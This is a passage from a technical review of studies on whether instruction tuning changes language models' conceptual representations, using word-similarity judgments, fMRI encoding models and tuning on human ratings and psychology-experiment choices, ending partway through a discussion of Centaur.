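$$P(A) = \sigma\big(h_C^\top M h_A - h_C^\top M h_B\big), \qquad M = W^\top W$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $W$ is a linear map fitted to some of the triplets. The researcher then scores the predictions on triplets made of other words. If the Qwen base model rises to the level of its tuned version, its vectors already held the relevant distinctions and tuning rearranged them. If a clear gap remains, the tuned vectors contain something that a linear reader can't get from the base vectors, and a stronger reader would have to show whether it is there at all.

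The 2,539 triplets are too few to fit $M$ without restrictions. Vectors in Qwen-2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so $M$ has about 6.4 million free entries. Even a fit with one weight per dimension would have more weights than there are triplets. A researcher would need to compress the vectors to a few dozen dimensions first, or use a much larger set of judgments. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread is an easier first check and needs no human data.

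### Concept structure from text prediction alone

If base models already hold human-like distinctions between concepts, fine-tuning has less to add. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked for such distinctions using only base models. They gave their main model, LLaMA3-70B, a few definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word defined, then a new definition and an arrow. They used the next-to-last layer's vector at the final arrow as the model's representation of the concept.

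These vectors agreed with several kinds of human judgment. SimLex-999 contains 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association. Similarities between the model's vectors had a rank correlation of 0.776 with those ratings, compared with 0.464 for fastText word vectors. For THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects, people looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. Picking the object outside the most similar pair of vectors matched individual human choices 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for fastText and a third for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, the highest possible score is about 67.7%.

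Category membership was also easy to recover. Xu and colleagues assigned each of 962 objects to the category with the nearest average vector, leaving the object itself out of the average, and classified 90.6% correctly across 23 categories. For features such as size or speed, they subtracted the vector of a concept at one extreme from that of a concept at the other, such as ant from whale for animal size, and ranked the category's other members along the resulting direction. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.817, and 48 combinations exceeded 0.5. Each direction came from only two examples, so there was little opportunity to learn the human ratings from the data.

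Increasing the number of example definitions from one to 24 raised the model's accuracy at naming the defined concept from 79.5% to about 89.4%. Its agreement with human similarity judgments also improved with more examples. The weights did not change, so a better context can bring a base model's vectors closer to human judgments, and a test on words without context may understate what the model encodes.

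The comparison with Linhardt and colleagues has limits. LLaMA3-70B is almost eight times the size of their largest model, and a definition supplies information that a single word doesn't. Xu and colleagues also don't test a tuned version, so they can't rule out that tuning would improve on these results. The model had room to improve on the odd-one-out task, but it did worst where people relied on colour or texture, and training on more text, whether instructions or not, seems unlikely to teach it much about either.

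Further training can move a base model's vectors towards human similarity judgments even when the training data contains no instructions. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) trained nine base models to predict any member of a set of synonyms instead of one exact word. The resulting models agreed with human ratings of sentence similarity more than models given ordinary next-token training on the same text. The candidate synonyms came from the base models' own predictions, so the training largely drew on distinctions that the models could already make. The format of the training data may also matter. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports that tuning on human sensorimotor ratings raised a model's average similarity to people from 0.16 to 0.41, whereas tuning in a question-and-answer format brought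 minimal gains.

### Answers compared with representations

Similarity judgments can also come from a model's written answers, and there the effect of tuning looks much larger. Linhardt and colleagues put the triplet question to their tuned models in words. The largest models' answers agreed with the human majority about as often as their vectors did, but the small models' answers did much worse:

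| Tuned model | Score from vectors | Score from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Invalid answers counted as wrong, but only 4% of Qwen-2.5-0.5B's answers were invalid, so formatting errors don't explain most of its low score. Its answers were no better than guessing, although cosine similarity between its vectors matched the majority's choice four times out of five. Whether or not tuning improved those vectors, the model's later layers evidently still make little use of the similarity information in them when it answers.

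Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used only the models' answers. They asked each of 77 models about 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The 128 objects came from THINGS. From each model's answers they fitted a vector of 30 numbers per object, placing objects close together if the model had often judged them similar. They then rotated and scaled these vectors to fit ones derived from 4.7 million human judgments, and calculated the share of variance explained ($R^2$). Instruction tuning predicted a good fit more strongly than model size, the amount of training data or any other property they examined, and it was again the strongest predictor when they repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

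Studdiford and colleagues conclude that post-training brings models' representations closer to those of people. But they computed their vectors from the models' answers, not from hidden states. A base model that often ignores the question will produce poor vectors even if its hidden states separate the objects well. The Gemma 3 results look like a case of this. The base model with 27 billion parameters reached an $R^2$ of 0.143, slightly below the 0.147 of the base model with 4 billion, while the tuned versions reached 0.460 and 0.438 respectively. It seems unlikely that the larger base model had learned no more about lions and banjos than the smaller one, and that tuning then taught both. Studdiford and colleagues also found that fastText vectors, which are learned from text alone and involve no question answering, fit the human data notably well.

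Both studies score the base and the tuned version of three models, which allows a rough comparison of vectors with answers:

| Model | Vectors, base to tuned (Linhardt and colleagues, share of choices matched) | Answers, base to tuned (Studdiford and colleagues, $R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.126 to 0.321 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.178 to 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.104 to 0.459 |

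The sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable because the scales and words differ. Still, the fit of the Gemma models' answers more than doubled while their vectors changed modestly. This suggests that tuning mainly taught the models to use distinctions they already represented.

Studdiford and colleagues also provide some evidence on which stage of post-training is responsible. The $R^2$ rose from the base model to the SFT checkpoint in all four models for which they scored both, from 0.123 to 0.168 in OLMo 2 1B, 0.179 to 0.347 in OLMo 2 7B, 0.299 to 0.392 in OLMo 2 13B and 0.241 to 0.293 in Instella 3B. Preference optimisation then added 0.01 in the 7B model, 0.014 in the 13B model and 0.081 in Instella. Their row for Llama 3.1, which appears to get worse with SFT, is probably mislabelled, because its "base" score is identical to the one they give elsewhere for the finished Tulu 3 model.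 With so few models, they treat the pattern as qualitative.

Testing whether tuning strengthens the link between vectors and answers requires measuring that link in each model before and after tuning. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer et al., 2026) provides a method and applies it to eight tuned models. In each trial, a model saw a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most related to it. The trials together paired every noun in a 5,000-noun vocabulary with every other. The researchers then correlated the similarities implied by these choices with the similarities between the model's hidden states. The choices also helped predict hidden-state similarities for words left out of the fitting, beyond what fastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states could predict. One version of the method averages a word's vector over 50 ordinary sentences, which suit a base model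 as well as a tuned one. Repeating the study this way on base versions would also avoid the difference in templates that makes the triplet results hard to interpret.

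## Comparisons with brain recordings

Brain recordings support the claim less consistently than word-similarity judgments do. Aw and colleagues found that tuned models match brain activity about 6% better than base models on average, though the gain nearly disappears in their larger models. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a better match in almost every tuned model. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from tuning. The three studies share some models, so we can narrow down why they disagree.

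### How an encoding model works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which follow changes in brain activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each one at regular intervals. An encoding model is a regression that predicts these signals from a language model's vectors for the text that the person was reading or hearing. If $X$ holds the vectors and $Y$ the signals, the fitted weights are

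$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and the recorded signals for text left out of the fitting.

In one of the datasets that Aw and colleagues used, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at one word every half second, while the scanner took a measurement every two seconds. The researchers proceeded as follows:

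1. They ran the language model on the chapter and saved each word's vector at one layer.
2. They reduced each vector to 10 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. They averaged the results over the words in each two-second interval.
4. For each measurement, they joined the averages from the four preceding intervals, because the blood-flow response peaks about six seconds after a word. This gave 40 numbers per measurement.
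5. They fitted the regression on three of the four scanning runs and predicted the fourth, taking each run in turn as the test.

They repeated this for every layer and reported the best one.

Because of the PCA step, a higher score after tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model's vectors contain more information. Even a fitted linear map can't use directions that PCA has discarded. Suppose a base model encodes whether a character is in danger along a direction that ranks fifteenth by variance, and PCA discards it. If tuning increases the variance along that direction until it ranks eighth, the regression can use it and the score may rise, even though the base model's vectors contained the same information.

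### The average gain and the larger models

Aw and colleagues compared eight base models with 17 tuned versions. Besides the *Harry Potter* recordings, they used recordings of nine people reading 384 separate sentences, six people reading 243, and five people listening to eight stories. They used signals only from language-responsive parts of the brain. Tuned models scored 6.2% higher on average, with gains of 6.9% on the sentences, 8.0% on the spoken stories and 3.8% on *Harry Potter*.

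The gains vary a great deal between models. The table gives scores averaged over the three datasets:

| Base model | Parameters | Tuned versions | Base score | Tuned scores | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 77M | 1 | 0.135 | 0.153 | +13% |
| T5-base | 250M | 2 | 0.162 | 0.161–0.163 | 0% |
| T5-large | 800M | 2 | 0.141 | 0.165–0.177 | +21% |
| T5-XL | 3B | 5 | 0.183 | 0.193–0.201 | +8% |
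| T5-XXL | 11B | 2 | 0.246 | 0.239–0.240 | −3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 7B | 2 | 0.226 | 0.223–0.235 | +1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13B | 2 | 0.220 | 0.225–0.229 | +3% |
| LLaMA-33B | 33B | 1 | 0.227 | 0.232 | +2% |

The ten tuned models with 3 billion parameters or fewer gained 9.6% on average, and the seven larger ones gained 0.8%. The biggest gains came from T5-large, whose base version scored oddly low, below a T5 model a third its size. Aw and colleagues also tested four GPT-2 models but left them out of the average because the models performed close to chance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. All four matched the brain recordings slightly less well after tuning, and including them would reduce the overall average gain to about 4.4%.

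Aw and colleagues suggest that some larger models had little room to improve. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. Researchers therefore estimate the highest reachable correlation, called the noise ceiling. The estimates were 0.359 for the sentences, 0.210 for the spoken stories and 0.104 for *Harry Potter*. The LLaMA base models already exceeded the estimates for the sentences and *Harry Potter*. On the spoken stories, where they scored only 0.133 to 0.154, tuning raised their scores by 7% on average, compared with 1.6% on the sentences and nothing on *Harry Potter*.

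This fits the explanation only loosely. In absolute terms, the LLaMA gains on the stories and the sentences were similar, at about 0.010 and 0.007. The GPT-2 models scored below the ceiling on all three datasets and still didn't improve. Several models also exceeded the ceiling, which is supposed to be the highest reachable score, so it must be too low. The paper names T5-XL as a model with little or no gain, but its figures show T5-XL improving by 5 to 10% and the larger T5-XXL getting worse.

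### Tuning with and without instructions

The released models differ in their training data and procedures, so the controlled experiment with LLaMA-7B is more informative. Aw and colleagues trained the model for three passes through the Alpaca data, and its brain score, measured at regular intervals, rose as training went on. The score of the copy trained without instructions also rose but stayed lower. In the renewable-energy example, that copy's training text included the topic and the finished paragraph but not the request to write one.

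Aw and colleagues conclude that both the additional text and learning to follow instructions improve the match with the brain. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Removing the instruction also shortened the input and made the answer harder to predict, so the two copies differed in more than whether they learned to follow instructions. The experiment also lacked a third copy trained on a similar amount of ordinary prose, which would have shown how much any further training on clean text contributes, whether or not the text consists of answers. The whole effect is small, with the finished Alpaca-7B scoring 0.235 and its base model 0.226.

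### World knowledge and reading times

Aw and colleagues see world knowledge as a key reason for the better match. Among the tuned models, brain scores had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. But brain scores correlated even more strongly with model size, at 0.95, and larger models generally know more, so size could explain the link with MMLU. The link looks much weaker among models of the same size. A T5-XL tuned on FLAN scored 49% on MMLU and one tuned on the GPT4ALL dataset scored 34%, yet their brain scores were nearly equal, at 0.200 and 0.195. Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B tuned on conversations, scored higher on MMLU than Alpaca-7B (47% against 40%) but had a lower brain score.

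Tuning also didn't generally help models predict how long people take to read each word. Aw and colleagues correlated the reading times of 179 people on ten stories with how improbable each word was under the model. In 8 of the 17 tuned models, the correlation stayed the same or fell. It barely changed for the LLaMA models but fell by about half or more for four of the T5 models tuned on FLAN. No model came near the noise ceiling of 0.858, so a ceiling effect can't explain the lack of improvement.

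This is only weak evidence against richer representations, because surprise depends on the model's output probabilities. Tuning trains a model to write answers, which can make it worse at predicting ordinary prose. In the supplement to Gao and colleagues' paper, the average next-word loss on the experiment's sentences rose from 4.88 for LLaMA-7B to 5.38 for Alpaca-7B and 5.26 for Vicuna-7B. A tuned model's vectors could therefore match brain activity more closely even if its predictions match human reading behaviour less well.

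### Attention and eye movements during reading

Gao and colleagues used recordings of about 50 native English speakers who read five science articles in a scanner that also tracked their eyes. The articles had 148 sentences in total, and participants saw one whole sentence at a time. *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (Nastase, 2025) reports that 15 to 25% of all eye movements in reading are jumps back to earlier words.

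The study compared these jumps with attention weights. An attention weight sets how much a later word's state draws on an earlier word's. Every layer has dozens of attention heads, each with its own weights. Gao and colleagues used the weights from all heads in a layer to predict how often a reader's eyes jumped back from one word to another, and then to predict the brain signal at the moments of those jumps. They chose this method because the eyes don't move through a sentence in order, so vectors computed in the order of the text wouldn't line up with the recordings.

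The scores below are for each model's best layer, relative to an estimated ceiling:

| Model | Eye movements | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 0.346 | 0.500 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.352 | 0.501 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.344 | 0.492 |
| LLaMA-13B (base) | 0.364 | 0.583 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.374 | 0.579 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.361 | 0.576 |
| LLaMA-30B (base) | 0.387 | 0.586 |
| LLaMA-65B (base) | 0.406 | 0.624 |

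Increasing model size from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised the brain score by 0.124. Tuning raised it by at most 0.001 and lowered it by up to 0.008, and none of the differences between base and tuned models of the same size was significant. The researchers also tested tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral, but compared them with LLaMA-7B instead of their own base models, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of tuning.

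The study provides strong evidence about attention but weak evidence about representations. Gao and colleagues compared the attention weights of base models with those of their tuned versions and found only small differences at every layer, except between LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. Two models with nearly the same attention weights will get nearly the same scores, even if tuning has changed their vectors.

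Tuning did change how attention responds to instructions. When the researchers put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or a request to paraphrase before each sentence, attention within the sentence changed significantly in the tuned models but not in the base models. Five random words made no such difference. The people in the scanner were only reading, so the recordings may have missed the situations where tuning matters most. Nastase also leaves open whether instruction tuning could improve the match on particular language tasks.

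A second experiment used recordings of 26 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Chinese. Gao and colleagues again report no difference between base and tuned models. Both versions of LLaMA 3 8B scored 0.158, but the base version of LLaMA 3 70B scored 0.199 and the tuned version 0.174, a difference the supplement lists as highly significant. Meta's tuned LLaMA 3 models also went through preference training, so SFT may not be responsible for the drop.

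### Higher similarity after alignment training

Ren and colleagues used representational similarity analysis instead of a regression. They used the same sentence recordings as Aw and colleagues, kept only the data from the five people who had completed all the experiments, and chose 1,000 voxels at random for each person. For the language models, they averaged the final-layer vectors of all tokens.

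Seven of their 23 models had been through SFT and no preference training:

| Base model | SFT version | Final layer, base to SFT | Middle layer, base to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber 7B | Amberchat | 0.204 to 0.226 | 0.212 to 0.243 |
| LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 0.210 to 0.222 | 0.220 to 0.236 |
| LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B v1.3 | 0.222 to 0.243 | 0.263 to 0.270 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 0.221 to 0.235 | 0.228 to 0.240 |
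| LLaMA-2-13B | Vicuna-13B v1.5 | 0.234 to 0.256 | 0.264 to 0.282 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT-alpha | 0.253 to 0.248 | 0.233 to 0.256 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT-beta | 0.253 to 0.257 | 0.233 to 0.266 |

The average gain was 5.9% at the final layer and 8.7% at the middle layer. With only five participants and standard deviations of about 0.014, no single gain is convincing on its own, but 13 of the 14 comparisons showed a gain.

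In two of the families, preference training after SFT raised the score further. Amber's final-layer score rose by 0.023 with SFT and by another 0.004 with direct preference optimisation. Mistral's rose by 0.004 with SFT (SFT-beta) and by another 0.010 with preference training (Zephyr). The tuned models also responded more to context. Adding "Please complete the following text:" before each text raised their similarity to the brain more than it did the base models'.

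Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment training matters more than size, because the tuned LLaMA-2-13B-chat scored higher than the LLaMA-2-70B base model. Gao and colleagues conclude that size matters more.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The average gain that Aw and colleagues report comes mostly from small T5 models, which the other two studies don't include. The five tuned LLaMA models in Aw and colleagues' study gained only 2.2%, which is much closer to Gao and colleagues' result.

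But the results also differ for the same models. All three studies tested Vicuna against its LLaMA base, and two of them used the same sentence recordings:

| Tuned model | Aw and colleagues, regression on sentence data | Gao and colleagues, attention on reading data | Ren and colleagues, similarity analysis, final layer | Ren and colleagues, similarity analysis, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
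| Vicuna-7B | −1.5% | −1.6% | +5.4% | +7.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | +2.7% | −1.2% | +9.3% | +2.7% |

Gao and colleagues tested a version of Vicuna trained on 70,000 conversations, while the other two studies both used the version trained on 125,000. So neither the model nor the source of the recordings can explain why Vicuna-7B improved in one of those two studies and not in the other. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the participants and voxels, the layer, and the measure.

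The result clearly depends on which layer is compared. Ren and colleagues attribute the lower score of Mistral SFT-alpha to poor training data, but at the middle layer the same model scored higher than its base. Aw and colleagues searched all layers of each model and compared the best ones. This method would miss a gain at one layer if the base model did equally well at another, which could happen if tuning only moved useful information between layers.

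The measure probably matters too, because similarity analysis is more sensitive than regression to the scale of individual dimensions. Aw and colleagues applied several measures to the same models in an appendix. Among them was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like similarity analysis, compares how texts relate to each other in the model and in the brain:

| Model | Regression, base to tuned | CKA, base to tuned | Similarity analysis, base to tuned |
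|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.76 to 0.72 | 1.94 to 2.44 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.90 to 0.94 | 2.25 to 2.55 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 to 1.02 | 1.81 to 2.00 | 0.65 to 0.63 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1.08 to 1.08 | 2.51 to 2.77 | 0.68 to 0.65 |

CKA rose by 10 to 26% in all four models, while the regression scores rose by about 1% on average. This is what we would expect if tuning mostly changes geometry. The similarity analysis scores fit this explanation less well because they rose for Gemma but fell for LLaMA-2, although Aw and colleagues describe the trend as consistent across measures. Ren and colleagues found instead that LLaMA-2 improved on a similarity analysis. They used random voxels rather than language areas and averaged over tokens at fixed layers, and either choice could explain the conflicting results.

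Brain recordings provide weak evidence that fine-tuning adds content to a model's representations. In models with 7 billion parameters or more, regression scores rise slightly in some cases and fall slightly in others, and even a consistent gain could be due to the PCA step or the penalty on large weights. Other measures show larger and steadier gains, but a change in geometry alone can raise scores on those measures.

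### What a brain score measures

A more basic objection is that a high brain score needn't reflect meaning at all. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) argue against relying too heavily on these scores. Brain signals vary with simple properties of a text, such as sentence length or a sentence's position in a passage. A language model's vectors also encode these properties, so a regression on the vectors can use them to predict part of the signal.

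The way researchers split the data can make this worse. Blood flow changes slowly, so measurements taken two seconds apart resemble each other. If researchers shuffle the measurements before splitting them into training and test sets, most test measurements have close neighbours in the training set. Vectors that reveal little more than the approximate place in the story can then produce good predictions. Aw and colleagues guarded against this in the *Harry Potter* data by testing on whole scanning runs and dropping ten measurements at each end. In the sentence data, several sentences come from each passage, and the paper doesn't specify whether sentences from one passage could appear in both sets. If they could, information about the passage's topic would improve the predictions.

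As with linear probes, such shortcuts needn't cancel out when one compares a base model with its tuned version, because tuning may make the topic or position of a sentence easier to read from the vectors. A fairer comparison would first fit a regression on the simple properties alone, then add each model's vectors and compare the improvements:

$$\Delta r = r(\text{simple properties} + \text{vectors}) - r(\text{simple properties})$$

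In every model, many attention weights just favour the first word, the preceding word or the word itself. Gao and colleagues removed these simple patterns before their main analysis, in which the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) scored 0.384 and LLaMA-30B scored 0.586. When they left the patterns in, the scores rose to 0.639 and 0.665. The patterns hid most of the difference between the two models, and they could hide a real effect of tuning in the same way.

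*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) fitted encoding models for listeners of Mandarin, English and French stories, and found that brain scores were robust across languages, layers and model architectures. Neither the predictability of the words nor the vectors' effective dimensionality explained how the scores varied between layers. The paper suggests that brain scores may mainly reflect stable correspondences in word meaning. If so, base models should already score well, and a measure that varies so little between architectures may be too insensitive to detect what fine-tuning adds.

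Evidence also links brain scores to linguistic competence. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to match brain activity less well, and they had lower linguistic competence than control models whose match was preserved. Models trained to match brain activity better outperformed the controls in every setting, but they didn't always outperform the original pretrained model, so a higher brain score doesn't guarantee a better language model.

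### Matches with particular brain regions

Averaging over the brain can also hide changes that differ between regions. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made specialised versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B for six domains, including numbers, space and social understanding. They used two methods, fine-tuning a small set of added weights on instructions and responses from the domain, and telling the model in its prompt to focus on the domain, without any training.

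For each domain, they took the brain regions that earlier fMRI studies associate with it and ranked the six versions by how well they predicted activity there compared with the rest of the brain. If specialisation made no difference, the version matching the domain would rank 3.5 on average. Its average rank was 1.94 for LLaMA with prompts, on recordings of people listening to stories. The matching version ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and 12 of these results were individually significant. Training on stylistic changes such as pirate English had no comparable effect. The average score over all regions hardly changed.

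The success of prompting supports the weak form of the claim. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the starting model could already compute vectors that suit these regions better. Sourati and colleagues similarly conclude that models trained on text may already contain the relevant representations, and that specialisation may make them more prominent. However, their study doesn't compare a base model with a general instruction-tuned version, and Gao and colleagues found no brain region where the two kinds of model differed significantly in their reading data.

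*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares two models that process video as well as text, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-8B, before and after instruction tuning. It reports a better match with brain activity after tuning. Both versions of each model received the instruction "Describe the video", which suits a model that has learned to follow instructions. Running both versions again without the instruction would show whether tuning had changed how the models represent the video itself or only how they respond to the instruction.

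## Training on one kind of human judgment and testing on others

Fine-tuning on human judgments also makes a model match people more closely on words, participants and experiments absent from its training data. This is good evidence that the effects of tuning can generalise. However, most of the evidence comes from the models' answers rather than their representations, and it is weaker for tests less like the training task.

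Suppose researchers tune a model on ratings of how strongly people experience English nouns by touch. The easiest test uses new nouns or new raters. Harder tests switch the ratings to Dutch or replace them with multiple-choice questions about which surface feels rough. The hardest test is a different kind of judgment, such as whether an action is wrong. A model can do well on new nouns just by learning to answer one question, but better moral judgments would suggest that tuning had changed something many judgments share.

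### Ratings of sensory experience and action

*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* covers most of these steps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The training data came from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, in which people rated English words from 0 to 5 on 11 dimensions. Six are senses, including sensations inside the body, and five are actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or mouth. A Dutch collection has ratings for the six senses. The researchers selected 3,930 pairs of translated words, set aside 1,572 pairs for testing, and tuned three copies of the model:

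- One copy trained on 25,938 English examples, each asking for one word's rating on one dimension.
- Another trained on 14,148 Dutch examples, which covered only the senses.
- The last trained on 800 multiple-choice questions in English about perception.

The researchers scored each word by taking the distance $d$ between the model's 11 ratings and the average human ratings, then converting it to a similarity of $1/(1+d)$. English tuning raised the mean similarity on the English test words from 0.16 to 0.41, which roughly means the typical error fell from 1.6 points per dimension to 0.4. The tuned model's ratings had a rank correlation above 0.8 with human ratings on seven of the 11 dimensions. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Most words score below 1 for taste, so the training data contained little variation to learn from.

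The improvement also carried over between languages. The table gives the scores from a representational similarity analysis of the model's ratings and people's:

| Tuning data | English test words, all 11 dimensions | Dutch test words, six senses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

On the Dutch words, English tuning achieved 87% of the gain from Dutch tuning. In the other direction the figure was 72%, but that comparison is less direct because the English test included ratings for actions, which the Dutch training data lacked. These results are strong evidence of transfer between languages. The transfer was made easier by the overlap in the concepts people rated in the two languages, since a multilingual model only had to apply what it had learned about "apple" and similar words to their translations.

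The Dutch-tuned model also improved on the actions themselves, from 0.105 to 0.345. Better use of the rating scale can't explain much of this gain, since the researchers standardised each dimension before comparing words. A likelier reason is that people often handle the things they experience strongly by touch, so learning to rate touch could help with rating hand action. This is only modest evidence of transfer between kinds of judgment, because both tasks ask how strongly people experience a word and use the same scale.

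Multiple-choice tuning transferred poorly to the ratings. It raised the representational similarity score significantly but left the mean word similarity at 0.16, and on five of the 11 dimensions the tuned model did no better than the original. The researchers conclude that the training objective matters more than exposure to human judgments. The format may well matter, but the English rating data had 32 times as many examples as the multiple-choice data, and the two sets of questions covered different material. Training on equal amounts of data about the same words in both formats would show the effect of format alone.

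### What the near-zero correlation shows

The correlation between the words' similarity scores before and after tuning was −0.047 for the English-tuned model and −0.152 for the Dutch-tuned one, so the words that GPT-4o-mini originally rated best were not the ones it rated best afterwards. The researchers take this as evidence that tuning reorganised the model's representations concept by concept, and say it rules out a simple global improvement.

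The correlation rules out an equal improvement for every word, but not a single correction applied to all of them. Suppose each of a model's ratings is half the human rating plus a small random error. The model does worst on the words that people rate highest. If tuning teaches it to double every answer, only the random errors remain. The scores before and after tuning will be almost uncorrelated, even though the model applies the same rule to every word and its representations may be unchanged.

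The rank correlations are better evidence that tuning did more than change how the model used the rating scale. Doubling every rating would leave the order of the words the same, but English tuning improved the rank correlation with people's ratings on every dimension. The correlation for vision started at −0.08, so tuning also changed which words the model rated as more visual. The exact size of some gains is uncertain, since the paper gives the original model's correlation for hand action as 0.51 in one place and 0.14 in another.

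It is still unclear whether the model's internal vectors changed in the same way, because the study's "representations" are lists of 11 ratings taken from the model's answers. The study also starts from GPT-4o-mini, which is already a post-trained chat model, so it compares a tuned model with a further tuned version of it and provides little evidence about what a base model encodes.

The training data contained no ratings for the test words, which favours the weak form of the claim. The model must have relied on what it had already learned about those words or similar ones. Tuning on 2,358 other words could have taught it which of its existing distinctions matter for a question about vision. As with the word triplets, fitting a linear map to an open base model's vectors would test this.

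The other correlations are also ambiguous. The English-tuned and Dutch-tuned models tended to do well on the same words, with a correlation of 0.368. The researchers interpret this as partial convergence on a shared way of representing concepts. But some words may be harder to rate than others, so two models with quite different vectors could make errors on the same ones. The multiple-choice model's scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the original model's, as one would expect if multiple-choice training had changed the ratings very little.

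### Training on choices from 160 experiments

Centaur extends this approach to a much wider range of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Tasks include choosing repeatedly between slot machines, remembering letters and picking the odd one out of three objects. Each example is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, choices and feedback.

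The loss covers only the person's choices, which makes this SFT with human choices as the answers. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's weights fixed and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. If $X$ is the input to a layer and $W$ its original weights, the layer's output becomes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where $L_1$ compresses the input to eight numbers, $L_2$ expands them again, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. Each adapter can therefore respond to only eight directions in its input. That is enough to amplify distinctions that Llama already makes, though adapters in many layers can combine to do something more complex. All the adapters together have only 0.15% as many parameters as Llama.

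The table compares Centaur with Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Each score is the average negative log-likelihood of people's actual choices, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
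| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, Centaur's score corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Fine-tuning improved the score in every experiment.

The new story was used in the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular place and a second choice there may earn a reward. People travelled by spaceship in the training data and by magic carpet in the test. The slot-machine test had three options, whereas the slot-machine experiments in Psych-101 had either two or more than three. These are fairly small changes to familiar tasks. Logical reasoning is a harder test, because Binz and colleagues left all such studies out of the training data. Centaur still did better than Llama there, but its score corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for the actual response, compared with 15%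 for Llama.

A model can score better on this measure without getting better at predicting which option people will choose. Suppose two models favour the same option, and people pick it 60% of the time. A model that gives that option a probability of 95% has an average loss of 1.23, while one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.67. Tuning on human choices could teach a model that people are inconsistent, which would help in almost any experiment. Adjusting Llama's overall confidence to fit human choices before the comparison would show how much of the gain comes from this.

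The comparison with the task-specific models is also flawed because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit these models to each person separately. Centaur can adapt to individuals without separate fitting because the transcript it is given includes each person's earlier choices.

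### Choice habits and changed instructions

Much of Centaur's success may come from these earlier choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in recognisable patterns, which a model can exploit without understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu) separates the task information from the choice history. Centaur outperformed the task-specific models even when its input didn't describe the task, but on other tasks it did worse than them when its input left out the choice history.

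Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. One of them asks people to decide which trees to plant in two gardens, by pressing one key to accept a tree and another to reject it. The researchers altered the input in three ways:

1. They removed the instructions but kept the account of each round, including the tree, the person's choice and the points earned.
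2. They removed everything except the sequence of choices.
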